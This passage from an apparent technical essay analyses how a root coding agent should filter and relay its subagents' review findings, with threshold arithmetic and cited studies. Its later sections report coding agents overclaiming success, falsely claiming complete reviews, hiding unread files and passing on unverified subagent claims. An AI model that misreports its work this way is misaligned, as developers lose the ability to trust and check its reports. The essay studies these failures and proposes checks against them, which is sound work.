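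A separate test on 400 cases compared ways of training the filter. The chosen version gives its verdict before its reasons. Its published rates imply that about 200 of the 400 comments were good, and that the filter kept 138 of those and dropped 62, which made up more than a quarter of everything it dropped. A version that reasoned before deciding had higher recall, but it took 31 seconds per comment instead of 1.7.

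At Kuaishou, Lu and colleagues tested their system on changes that had later caused the company losses. Their percentages are consistent with a set of 45 such changes, so the validator probably reduced the number of serious bugs caught from 14 to 9. Three quarters of the comments it kept were still false alarms. They attribute its wrong rejections to errors carried over from earlier stages, slightly wrong line positions, limits on input length and random variation in the scores.

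Those results are for one model, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. With Mistral Large, the validator lowered the share of false alarms from 91.1% to 87.1% and lost none of the serious bugs. With a smaller Llama model, it lost nearly all of them. A filter can sometimes remove bad findings without losing good ones, but how many good ones it loses depends a good deal on the model. All of these models are old, and newer ones may be much better at both finding bugs and filtering out false alarms.

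Atlassian's classifier uses only the text of a comment, without reading the code. Atlassian trained it on more than 53,000 past comments, each labelled by whether the code's author later changed the line it was attached to. The classifier can learn which kinds of comment tend to lead to edits, but it can't check whether a particular comment is true. When Atlassian extended the reviewer from a few repositories to all of its own, the share of comments that led to a change fell from about 40% to 33%. It recovered after Atlassian retrained the classifier on the wider data. Atlassian acknowledges that its earlier, simpler filters raised precision but lowered recall, but gives no figures for the drop in recall.

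Better information may help as much as a better filter. In an Atlassian trial of only 34 runs, giving the reviewer more context about the pull request raised the share of comments that led to a change, from 45.9% to 59.3%.

Uber's 65% depends on an unusual way of deciding whether an author has addressed a comment. The system reviews the final version of the code five times and counts the comment as addressed if no similar comment comes back. Five runs are unlikely to all miss a real, unfixed problem. But a false alarm may also fail to come back, because the model produces it only occasionally. A false alarm that appears in one run out of ten would be absent from all five reruns 59% of the time, and would then count as addressed even if nobody had touched the code.

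Roy Choudhary and colleagues compare the 65% with 51% for human reviewers. The human figure comes from internal audits and uses a stricter standard, counting only comments that the author both considered a bug and addressed. People also write comments that don't call for an immediate fix, such as questions about the design.

Anthropic's figure of under 1% counts only the findings that engineers marked as incorrect, so it leaves out wrong findings that they ignored. Anthropic also reports that 54% of its own pull requests now get substantive comments, up from 16%. Its reviews cost $15 to $25 and take about 20 minutes on average, far more than Cloudflare's. The extra time doesn't necessarily make the reviews better, since *CodeReviewBench* (2026) found no significant correlation between speed and score among 25 review tools tested on 50 pull requests.

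### What acceptance rates leave out

Most of these companies judge their filters by some form of acceptance rate, the share of posted comments that developers mark as useful or act on. This rate doesn't cover the comments that the filter withheld.

Suppose the subagents report 100 findings, of which 40 are good, and developers accept exactly the good ones they see. A strict filter shows 20 findings, 16 of them good, so its acceptance rate is 80%, but it withholds 24 good findings. A looser filter shows 50 findings, 35 of them good, so its acceptance rate is 70%, and it withholds only 5 good findings. A team that looks only at acceptance rate will keep making its filter stricter.

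Acceptance also favours findings that are easy to act on. ByteDance tracks how often developers change a flagged line afterwards, whatever their reason. Developers changed the line after 31.5% of comments about spelling mistakes and 18.9% of comments about errors in algorithms or business logic. Spelling mistakes are no more important, but they take seconds to fix. A comment about business logic may require a conversation with someone else, and it may also be wrong more often. ByteDance still uses this rate, along with precision, to decide which review rules to retire.

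Atlassian has seen the same pattern. Its *What is Rovo Dev Code Reviews?* reports that developers resolved 36% to 43% of comments about readability, bugs and maintainability, but were less likely to resolve design comments straight away because these often need broader changes or more discussion. It recommends focusing on the types of comments that developers resolve.

For the refund test, this kind of measure would count the most useful outcome as a failure. The developer might read the objection, ask a colleague, learn that the returns period is now 60 days and correct the policy file. The flagged line in the test would not change, so the comment would count as unresolved. A classifier trained on this measure would learn to score similar comments lower.

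Once a filter learns to suppress a type of comment, it stops getting evidence that could correct it. Uber's system removes categories of comments that developers have rated poorly. If the reviewing model later becomes much better at one of those categories, developers won't see the better comments and so can't rate them. Atlassian's training labels have the same gap, because only posted comments have outcomes.

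Explicit ratings aren't enough either, and they are scarce. *HalluJudge* (2026) collected 2,000 comments from Atlassian's reviewer over three months, and 557 of them had a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Ratings also depend on who gives them. For one set of comments from the Google tool, developers rated 54% as useful and independent raters 60%.

To measure how many good findings a filter drops, a team needs a way to identify good findings that doesn't depend on the filter's output. Engineers could review a random sample of the dropped findings, which would take fairly little effort, but none of these companies has published such a check. A team could also test the filter on code with known problems. ByteDance and Kuaishou did this, and Uber does it with a small benchmark but doesn't publish the recall. ByteDance says it prioritized precision partly because finding every real problem takes so much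 human effort and some defects appear only after months of use.

Tests on known problems are also limited, because they can only show whether the filter drops warnings about the kinds of problem they include. ByteDance's 1,397 cases come from a list of categories such as null pointers, spelling errors and unoptimized loops. The list has no category for mistaken requirements, so the recall measured on these cases wouldn't change if the filter dropped every warning like the refund reviewer's.

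## How strict should the filter be?

How strict the filter should be depends on how harmful it is to show the user a bad finding, how harmful it is to withhold a good one, and how likely each finding is to be good.

### The threshold for one finding

Let B be what a good finding is worth to the user and C the attention that a bad one costs, both in the same unit, such as minutes of the developer's time. If a finding has probability p of being good, showing it gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. The expected gain is

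pB − (1 − p)C

Withholding the finding gains and loses nothing, so the root model should show it when this expression is above zero, which means when

p > C / (B + C)

If a good finding saves an hour and a bad one wastes twenty minutes, B is three times C and the threshold is 25%. If B and C are equal, the threshold is 50%. B is what the developer gains by seeing the finding rather than not seeing it. A bug that will crash the program at the next test run has a low B, because the developer would discover it within minutes anyway.

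We can use the same quantities to compare whole filters. Suppose the subagents return 40 findings, 10 of them good. A lenient filter that keeps 90% of the good findings and 20% of the bad ones shows 9 good and 6 bad. A strict filter that keeps 60% of the good and 5% of the bad shows 6 good and, on average, 1.5 bad. The lenient filter is worth 9B − 6C to the developer, and the strict one is worth 6B − 1.5C. Showing everything is worth 10B − 30C.

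| Value of a good finding | Strict filter | Lenient filter | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| B = C | 4.5C | 3C | −20C |
| B = 1.5C | 7.5C | 7.5C | −15C |
| B = 5C | 28.5C | 39C | 20C |
| B = 30C | 178.5C | 264C | 270C |

The strict filter is better when B equals C, the two filters tie when B is 1.5C, and the lenient one is better when B is 5C. When B is above 24C, the developer would do best with no filter. Yet in every row, the strict filter would have an acceptance rate of 80%, compared with 60% for the lenient one.

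The filters tie at B = 1.5C because the lenient one shows 3 more good findings and 4.5 more bad ones. Of those extra findings, 40% are good, which is exactly the threshold when B = 1.5C. A team deciding whether to loosen its filter therefore needs to know what share of the *extra* findings would be good, rather than the share among all the findings it already shows. In ByteDance's test on 400 comments, for example, more than a quarter of the comments that the filter dropped were good. Dropping all of them was better on average only if the benefit of showing a good comment was less than three times the harm of showing a bad one.

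### OpenAI's code reviewer

OpenAI uses nearly the same rule for the code reviewer it trained as part of its Codex models. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give the value of a finding as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

The developer has to check a finding whether or not it is right. Subtracting the effort of checking from what a true finding saves gives B, and adding it to the harm of a false alarm gives C, so the threshold is the same as before. Keeping that effort as a separate term makes it clearer that B can be negative even for a true finding, if checking it takes more effort than it saves. Trębacz and colleagues mention a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook, which no reviewer should report, however certain the finding is.

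The term also matters for the refund test. The reviewer's objection is quick to check, so C is very small if the reviewer names the files and lines. The root model can then reasonably pass on the objection even if it has doubts about it.

OpenAI chose to favour precision over recall. Trębacz and colleagues argue that developers bypass a slow or noisy tool, so it protects nobody, and that many supposed issues are false alarms or come from misreading what the user intended. They accepted "modestly reduced recall" to gain developers' trust, but give no figure for the loss. They call their balance an opinionated guess and let users change it through task instructions or an AGENTS.md file. The guidelines they tried range from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible. OpenAI had already built a similar adjustable tradeoff into CriticGPT, a 2024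 model that criticised ChatGPT's code.

Better information can reduce both missed problems and false alarms, which changing the filter's threshold alone cannot do. When GPT-5 saw only the changed lines, it found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. When it could also see the whole repository and run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms.

While training models to write code, OpenAI uses a different checker, designed to catch as many mistakes as possible, and tolerates its false alarms. This fits the threshold rule, because C is low when no developer has to read the output. The training checker can also use extra information about the task, whereas the deployed reviewer often has to guess what the developer wanted. Trębacz and colleagues want the reviewer to avoid claiming too much about intent. That is a sensible precaution against false alarms,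 but it may also suppress specification warnings, because objecting to a request usually involves a claim about what the developer really wants.

By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI, and over 80% of the reactions to its comments were positive. Within OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Of those comments, 46% led to a change, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests by people.

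If a code change means that a comment was good, then 52.7% of the comments were good, and they are worthwhile overall as long as a good one helps at least nine tenths as much as a bad one hurts, which is an easy standard to meet. But this doesn't show that the filter has the right strictness. That depends on the comments just below the threshold, and OpenAI gives no outcomes for those.

Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee. This would raise B, because developers who trust a clean review are less likely to find a withheld problem in some other way. Withholding a good finding would therefore do more harm as a precise reviewer earns more trust.

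### Different thresholds for different findings

Findings that differ in value need different thresholds. If the benefit of an ordinary finding about the code is four times the harm of a false alarm (B = 4C), the threshold is 20%. If the benefit of a specification warning is nineteen times that harm, its threshold is 5%.

Suppose an ordinary finding and a specification warning each have a 10% chance of being right. Showing the ordinary finding loses 0.5C on average, while showing the warning gains 1C. A filter with a single threshold of 20% would withhold both, including the warning it should show, while one with a single threshold of 5% would show both, including the ordinary finding it should withhold.

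Nineteen is only an illustration, but there are good reasons to expect a high value. A wrong specification can make all of the work useless, while a bug usually spoils only part of it. Later checks are also less likely to catch a wrong specification, because the tests may contain the same mistake. In the refund example every test passes, so if the root model drops the objection, the problem may go unnoticed until a customer finds it.

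Still, the kind of finding is only a rough guide to its value. A warning that the request misspells a file name is about the specification but matters very little, while catching a bug that deletes customer records may justify far more than nineteen false alarms. A team could set thresholds by stakes instead, but would then depend on the models to judge them.

The root model also needs an estimate of p, and the severity labels that reviewers attach to findings don't help much. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), models reviewed 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. Reviewers from a different developer than the model that wrote the material labelled 70% of their correct findings and 55% of their false alarms as major or critical. Some of those false alarms may have been real defects that nobody had planted.

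The argument for a low threshold has a limit. At a threshold of 5%, the weakest warnings that get through are wrong nineteen times out of twenty, and a developer who sees many of these will stop reading warnings, including the true ones. C then has to include the value of the true warnings that go unread.

Suppose a false warning takes one minute of attention and a true warning is worth nineteen. If each false warning also makes the developer 10 percentage points less likely to read the next true one, the expected loss grows by 10% of nineteen minutes, or 1.9 minutes. C, the total loss from a false warning, then rises from 1 to 2.9 minutes, and the threshold for reporting rises from 5% to 13%. The root model should now withhold a warning with a 10% chance of being right. If each false warning lowers the chance of reading the next true one by 1 point instead, the threshold rises only to about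 6%.

The lowest workable threshold therefore depends on how quickly developers lose patience. Cloudflare and OpenAI both warn that developers ignore or bypass noisy reviewers, but neither says how quickly this happens. It probably depends on how often mistaken objections appear, since a developer may forgive one a month but not one in every task.

### Two screeners in series or in parallel

A finding usually has to get past both the reviewer and the root model. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) studies how such arrangements combine their members' errors. It covers organisations that choose between projects, but the same arithmetic applies here.

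In their hierarchy, two bureaus screen projects in series. The lower bureau sends the projects it approves to the higher one, so a project needs both approvals. In their polyarchy, two firms screen projects in parallel and decide separately, so one firm can accept a project that the other rejects. If each screener accepts a project with probability p, the hierarchy accepts it with probability p² and the polyarchy with probability 1 − (1 − p)².

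Suppose each screener passes 90% of good findings and 30% of bad ones. The last column of the table applies these rates to the same 40 findings as before, 10 of them good.

| Arrangement | Good findings passed | Bad findings passed | Shown, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One screener | 90% | 30% | 9 good, 9 bad |
| Two in series | 81% | 9% | 8.1 good, 2.7 bad |
| Two in parallel | 99% | 51% | 9.9 good, 15.3 bad |

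The two arrangements treat a finding differently only when the screeners disagree about it. In the discussion paper that preceded the article, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) show that the parallel arrangement is better exactly when the disputed items are worth accepting on average. Here the screeners disagree about 1.8 good findings and 12.6 bad ones, so one disputed finding in eight is good. The parallel arrangement is therefore better when B is more than seven times C.

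With the values assumed earlier, an ordinary finding at B = 4C should need both approvals, but a specification warning at B = 19C should need only one. This assumes that specification warnings are as likely to be good as ordinary findings, and that models judge both equally well, which may not be true. A gatekeeper design requires approval from both the reviewer and the root model for every finding, which suits ordinary findings better than specification warnings.

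In Sah and Stiglitz's model, screeners in series should be more lenient than screeners in parallel, because a second screener checks whatever the first one approves. By the same reasoning, a reviewer that reports to a filtering root model should report more freely than one that writes directly to the developer. If a team tells both the reviewer and the root model to report only serious and certain problems, it applies the same strict rule twice and may lose more good findings than it meant to.

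Sah and Stiglitz assume that the lower bureau sends up its approval without the evidence. A root model can do better than their higher bureau because it also reads the reviewer's reasons. Their later article, *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), adds committees, where the organisation must also choose how many members have to agree.

### When the screeners make the same mistakes

The figures of 81% and 9% hold only if the screeners' errors are independent, meaning that the root model is no more likely to misjudge a finding when the reviewer has misjudged it. Independence is doubtful when both screeners are the same model. If they always gave the same verdict, a second screener would change nothing, and either arrangement would pass 90% of good findings and 30% of bad ones.

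Most real cases probably lie in between. If each screener passes a share p of findings and their verdicts have correlation r, two screeners in series pass p² + r × p(1 − p), with p and r measured separately for good and bad findings. With r at 0.5 in both groups, they pass 85.5% of good findings and 19.5% of bad ones. The second screener then removes only 35% of the bad findings that the first let through, instead of the 70% it would remove if r were 0.

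*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026), an independent researcher's preprint, provides some of the most relevant evidence on code. GPT-5.6 Terra repeatedly checked short Python functions that Claude Haiku 4.5 had written. Of these, 110 passed the tests the models could see but failed hidden ones, and 150 passed both. Dong counted a function as flagged if any check raised a blocking objection, which is the parallel arrangement.

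One reading flagged 10.7% of the defective functions, and eight readings flagged 30.0%. If every reading had an independent 10.7% chance of catching each defect, eight would have caught about 60%. Some defects are evidently much harder for this model to see than others, and rereading the code doesn't help much with those.

The extra readings also raised false alarms, and by the eighth the model had flagged 16.0% of the functions that passed every test. Recall rose by about 1.7 percentage points for each additional point of false alarms, but only about 11% of the functions that passed the visible tests were defective. Among 100 such functions, seven more readings would flag about two more defective ones and ten more sound ones, so they would be worthwhile only if B were at least about five times C.

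Even twenty readings by three models left 57 of the 110 defective functions unflagged. In 44 of those cases, two model raters judged that the written specification didn't settle what the hidden tests expected. If they were right, repeated review tends to miss defects where the request is unclear. The evidence is fairly weak, because the raters classified the cases afterwards, no human checked them, and one rater was the AI agent that had run the studies. Other models did flag some of the unclear cases.

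Changing the auditor's instructions seems to have helped more than asking it again. In an exploratory comparison on 56 defective functions, Dong added one sentence telling the auditor to find what the visible tests did not cover. The auditor then flagged 25 of the functions in a single reading, up from 10. False alarms may have risen too, though the sample was too small to be sure.

Outside code, errors in a single model's answers can be very highly correlated. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open-weight models to estimate quantities that nobody could look up exactly. Across questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906. N answers with correlation r are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)r) independent answers, so thirty answers from one model were equivalent to about 1.1.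 On any given question, a model's answers scattered independently around a wrong value, so averaging more of them could not correct the error.

The 0.906 figure comes from mostly small models on a task other than code review, so it is not an estimate for a root model and its reviewer. But *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) supports the same conclusion for newer models, including GPT-5.4, that scored conversations. Repeated calls to the same model agreed so closely that taking a majority vote added little.

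Using different models helps, but less than one might hope. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's data, the correlation between different models was 0.591. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine model judges was equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce less than one such item in the whole test.

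In review tasks, Song found that two sessions of the same model shared 52% to 62% of their findings, compared with 37% to 46% for sessions of different models. Findings from two reviews by Claude Opus 4.6, which had also written the material, matched 42.7% of the planted errors. With one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4, the figure was 56.7%. That was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from adding a stronger reviewer rather than from using different models. Song also couldn't check the Claude records against the model's raw output.

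OpenAI has the same problem with its own reviewer, because the same model writes and reviews Codex's code. Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer recovered more of the known issues in human-written code than in Codex's. This could be because the model misses the same kinds of mistakes when reviewing as when writing, or because the two kinds of code differ in how hard they are to check. The researchers consider the reviewer similarly effective on both so far, judging by how often its comments lead to changes.

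Agreement between copies of one model is weaker evidence than it looks. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* that repeated samples can agree on a wrong answer as strongly as on a right one, and call agreement "graded evidence, not certification". If five identical reviewers all raise the same objection, or all raise none, the root model shouldn't count that as five independent judgments.

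A root model can make its check more independent by using evidence the reviewer didn't have. If it only rereads the reviewer's report on the refund test, it will probably repeat any mistake the reviewer made. It could instead run the refund function on an order returned on day 45, with a different order number from the one in the test. The function would refuse the refund, which would expose the implementer's special case without relying on either model's judgement.

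## How faithful is the root model's report to what the subagents found?

A well-chosen threshold helps the developer only if the root model accurately reports the findings that pass it. Apart from any findings the root model drops on purpose, its account of the work can mislead in three ways.

An omission leaves out something the developer needs to judge the work. Suppose the refund reviewer writes that it found no errors in the payment code, but couldn't run the payment tests because the test database was down. If the root model reports only that the reviewer found no errors, the developer will assume that the tests ran.

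The root model distorts a finding when it reports the finding but changes its meaning. For example, the reviewer writes that the refund function returns the full price for one particular order number, and the root model reports that the function now handles late returns.

A false claim of success is a statement that work is finished or correct when the evidence doesn't support it. For example, the implementer runs one test after its last edit, and the root model reports that the whole test suite passes.

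Errors in the root model's report can also come from the subagents. If the implementer wrongly claimed that the whole test suite passed, a root model that repeats the claim still misleads the developer, even though it copied the claim accurately. More accurate copying would fix only the errors that the root model introduces.

### What gets lost in rewording

LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, published an early measurement of what rewording costs. Fu-Hinthorn (2025), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Architectures*, ran three designs on the first 100 retail tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer-service requests. All three used GPT-4o:

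- A single agent had every tool and every instruction.
- In the swarm, subagents handed the conversation to one another, and whichever was active answered the customer directly.
- In the supervisor design, subagents did the work but only the supervisor could answer, as in a gatekeeper design.

Fu-Hinthorn also gave the agents up to six unrelated domains to ignore, such as a pharmacy and a restaurant, each with 19 tools and its own instructions. The single agent was slightly ahead with one extra domain, but its score fell sharply with two or more. The swarm did slightly better than the supervisor throughout. Fu-Hinthorn attributes the supervisor's lower score to "translation", meaning that it had to restate what the subagents had written and sometimes got it wrong.

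The first version of the supervisor had done much worse. Fu-Hinthorn removed the supervisor's routing messages from the subagents' contexts, tried different names for the delegation tool, and added a tool called `forward_message`, which sends a subagent's reply to the user without the supervisor rewriting it. Together, these changes raised the score by nearly 50%. The forwarding tool reduced paraphrasing errors, but Fu-Hinthorn doesn't say how much of the gain came from it.

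These results may not carry over to coding agents. GPT-4o is an old model, and there seems to be no published replication on code. Each task also needed only one subagent, so the supervisor could forward the reply unchanged, whereas a root model with six reviews to reconcile has to combine them.

Newer models can still have the problem. In the LangChain forum post *Preventing sub agents structured output post processing in a deep agent*, SeccoMaracuja describes a root model running on GPT-5.2 that often reworked its subagents' tables and database queries when the developer wanted them passed on unchanged. We can't judge from one complaint how common this is, but paraphrase is riskier with code than with prose because a query with one column renamed may not run.

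A root model can also replace a correct finding with its own mistaken belief. *Lost in Delegation* (2026), which studies web search, quotes a root model that rejected its subagent's correct date of 2016 for the novel *A Gathering of Shadows*. The root model thought the book came out in 2022 and concluded "Subagent is wrong." The root model in a coding agent could make the same mistake if it remembered an old version of a library and overruled a subagent that had just read the current documentation.

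### The case for a central check

A root model that only reworded the subagents' reports would be worse than letting them answer directly, but a root model can also compare their work and catch mistakes. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested this across 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark, giving each design the same computing budget.

In the independent design, several agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. In the centralized design, a root model directs the subagents and cross-checks their work before combining it.

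| | Single agent | Independent | Centralized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success, all six benchmarks | 46.6% | 37.0% | 46.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |
| Trace-level error amplification | 1.0 | 17.2 | 4.4 |

The last row shows the extra work that coordination failures cause, which Kim and colleagues estimate from the tokens in the transcripts. It doesn't mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. On the averages in the table, independent agents failed about 1.2 times as often as a single agent, and centralized agents failed about as often as a single agent. In the researchers' regression, error amplification had no significant effect of its own on performance once they controlled for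 measures such as efficiency.

A central check seems to recover most of what is lost by splitting up the work, but on average it adds no further benefit. The effect varies widely between tasks. On financial analysis, where agents could study regulation, company filings and operations separately, centralized coordination raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. On PlanCraft, it halved the success rate. In one PlanCraft example, the root model assigned one agent to look up a recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the item, although only the third agent was needed.

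The centralized design did slightly worse than a single agent on SWE-bench Verified and clearly worse on the other coding benchmark. Each combination covered only 20 tasks, so any single result has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way, and the smaller difference means little.

The central design had a clearer advantage in keeping track of facts. Kim and colleagues counted context omissions, where an agent fails to use earlier information that it needs for the current step. The rate was 15.8% to 25.2% at baseline, 24.1% for independent agents and 8.3% with central coordination. So a root model that loses details when it rewrites a report may still connect facts that no subagent would have connected. For example, if the shop's developer had mentioned a new returns period earlier in the conversation, only the root model could connect that remark with the reviewer's objection.

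However, the study mainly measures whether the agents completed the task. A root model can fix an issue correctly and still describe the work inaccurately, which these success rates would not show.

### What never leaves the subagent

It is hard to say how often agents withhold something important. Cemri and colleagues (2025) created MAST, a widely used classification that sorts 14 kinds of multi-agent system failure into three categories. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that specification problems made up 41.77% of the failures Cemri's team found, misalignment between agents 36.94%, and faulty checking of the result 21.30%. Those figures come from more than 200 transcripts, and *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports that the accompanying dataset contains over 1,600.

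*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) breaks the categories down further, in figures it presents as coming from its own agents' transcripts:

| Kind of failure | Rate |
|---|---|
| Withholding relevant information | 0.8% |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| Checking the result incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |
| Checking the result incorrectly | 9.1% |

The rates for each type of misalignment between agents add up to the category's total, so they seem to be shares of all failures rather than of all runs. On these figures, faulty checking is about twenty times as common as withheld information.

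The 0.8% is still weak evidence that omissions are rare. A reader can see a bad check in a transcript, but won't notice that an agent withheld something without knowing what is missing. The category also covers omissions in messages between agents, not in the root model's report to the user.

*Lost in Delegation* describes an omission of this kind. A root model told its subagent to get GDP growth figures from the World Bank's website. The subagent couldn't open the page because of the site's policy on automated visitors, but it didn't report this, so the root model kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. Instructing subagents to report failed retrievals brought only limited gains.

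### How often reports overstate the work

The evidence on false claims is much better. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the records of what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37.24%). A report counts even if its only fault is a wrong explanation of work that succeeded, so this figure is not the share of tasks left unfinished.

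They also collected cases in which a user challenged the agent and it admitted the error, to see what kinds of claim go wrong. Of the 339 claims they could classify, 69.3% overstated success. The share may be lower among errors that nobody challenges, because a user is more likely to notice a broken feature than a faulty explanation.

In one case, a user reported that database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and wrote that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The new code split its SQL instructions into chunks and threw away any chunk that began with a comment, and every chunk did. The agent had changed the code, so a quick look at the edit could have seemed to confirm its report. Sorting out such problems took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and nearly 13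 minutes of the agent's time.

That study also included sessions with agents that had no subagents. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of subagents directly. They planted defects in some of the files in several collections and asked 12 models to review them, in tasks that included a security audit and a check before a software release. A program then worked out from the transcripts which files the agents had read. The test was lenient, since a file counted as covered if the agents had seen a single line found nowhere else.

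The agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those, the report falsely claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading. In one release check, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read all 221 modules, "not a sample". It had opened 175, and one it skipped contained a planted defect.

In another experiment, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents for six of the models, with 600 runs in each condition. The last row of the table is derived from the two above it.

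| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Files at least partly read, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reports, as a share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports, in total | 276 | 183 |

With subagents, fewer reviews were incomplete, so the number of misleading reports fell by a third. But the root model was less likely to disclose the gaps that remained. It disclosed 66 of 342 gaps when it worked alone and only 12 of 195 when it delegated.

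One possible reason is that a root model has a record of which files it opened when it reads them itself, but may have only its subagents' summaries when it delegates. If a subagent skips ten files and doesn't report it, the root model may repeat the subagent's claim with no evidence that it is false. The published rates don't separate these cases from ones where the root model invented the claim. This can't be the whole explanation, because the GPT models hid nearly all their gaps even when they did all the reading themselves.

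These rates probably overstate the problem in everyday use. Smyth and colleagues built large collections with evidence scattered across files, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. But every collection fit in the models' context windows, so the agents could have read everything.

### What the companies report

Developers of these models acknowledge the problem in their system cards, which describe pre-release testing. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, which warns that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, which lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding. The Opus 5 *System Card* (2026) also reports that testers found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

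Newer models may be reporting their work more honestly. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to falsely claim to have completed a task. According to Digital Applied (2026), a commercial blog, the system card for Claude Fable 5 lists a 4.6% rate of dishonest summaries of code work, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6.

Yet in Smyth and colleagues' main test, Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of its 53 incomplete runs. The two results come from different tests and don't contradict each other, but a low rate on one kind of report doesn't guarantee a low rate on another.

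Smyth and colleagues suspect that training contributes to the problem. A grader that sees only the final report may score one that claims completeness higher than one that admits a gap. They didn't test this, though OpenAI has given a similar explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3.

*AgentSWE* (2026), which has coding agents build and improve other agents, suggests that a root model with limited time should check its subagents' claims of success first. Nine of the agents' final reports conflicted with the records, and in all nine the agent claimed to have finished. In four of them, the agent wrote that its code worked or that it had verified the code, although the code had never run in its final form. None of the 21 reports in which an agent admitted failure or partial completion conflicted with the records.

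### Rerunning the tests

The most direct check is for the root model to run the tests itself after the last edit, so the result is in its own context and it doesn't have to rely on the implementer's report. This would expose an implementer that tested an earlier version of the code, or ran one test and reported running them all.

A small test suite finishes in seconds, but a large one can take an hour and need a working database. The test output also uses up the root model's context, although a program can cut it down to the failures. If some tests fail at random, the root model may spend more time investigating a failure unrelated to the change.

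A test run also confirms only what the tests check, and the refund suite passes even with the implementer's special case. The root model would have to report as well that the change makes only one order number pass.

### Pointing to the evidence

The root model can cite the file and line behind each claim. These citations take little effort to write and let a developer check a doubtful claim in seconds. However, they also make the report take longer to read, and a long list of them may discourage the developer from checking at all.

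Citations work better if the root model copies the line instead of describing it. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a faulty mathematical proof, in some runs it restated the bad step in its correct form and then approved the proof. A paraphrase can therefore hide an error that should be reported. Exact quotations are harder to get wrong because a program can compare them with the file and reject any that don't match.

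Citing lines does little about omissions, since no agent can cite a line from a file it never opened. A coding tool could partly address this by adding its own count to the root model's report, such as "175 of 221 files opened". Smyth and colleagues already compute such a figure from the transcripts without using a model. The count would not show how carefully the agents read those files.

Another approach is to write the subagent's report from the record of its actions. *AOrchestra* (2026) gives a model the original task and the subagent's transcript, and asks it to list what the subagent completed and what remains. A failed test run would then be less likely to be left out of the report, though the model that reads the transcript can make mistakes too.

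Yang and colleagues built a similar checker, which uses GPT-6 Astra to pick out the claims in a report and compare each one with the records. On 419 reports it scored 93.06% on macro-F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports. The same model scored about 13 percentage points lower when it was only asked to find unfaithful claims. The result still needs independent confirmation, because the researchers who designed the checker also labelled the reports.

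Both methods need a model to read a transcript that may be very long. If the root model read it, the transcript would fill the context that delegation was meant to keep free, as happened to Garg. A separate model can read it instead and return only the discrepancies, but this makes every report slower and more expensive.

### Forwarding the subagent's own words

Forwarding a subagent's output verbatim prevents distortion because the root model can't paraphrase it. In the strictest version, the root model doesn't decide whether to forward the output. In reply to SeccoMaracuja, another forum member suggested turning the subagent into a tool with the setting `return_direct`, which sends its output straight to the user. The agent's loop then stops, so the root model can't check the output, combine it with another report or continue the task. LangChain's `forward_message` is less strict because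 the supervisor decides when to use it, but a supervisor that fails to recognise an important reply can still paraphrase it or leave it out.

Forwarding everything would leave the developer with the overlapping reports that the root model was supposed to combine. Subagents also write for the root model, so their reports may refer to instructions that the developer has never seen. Forwarding would also pass on false claims unchanged, for example if the implementer says that every test passes when it ran only one.

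Quoting therefore works best for a few findings where the exact wording matters, alongside a summary of the rest. In the refund example, the root model could condense the five trivial remarks into a sentence and quote the reviewer's objection in full. The developer would have one more line to read, but a shorter paraphrase such as "the reviewer raised a question about refund dates" would leave out the conflict between the test and the policy.

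## When should the root model push back on the request itself?

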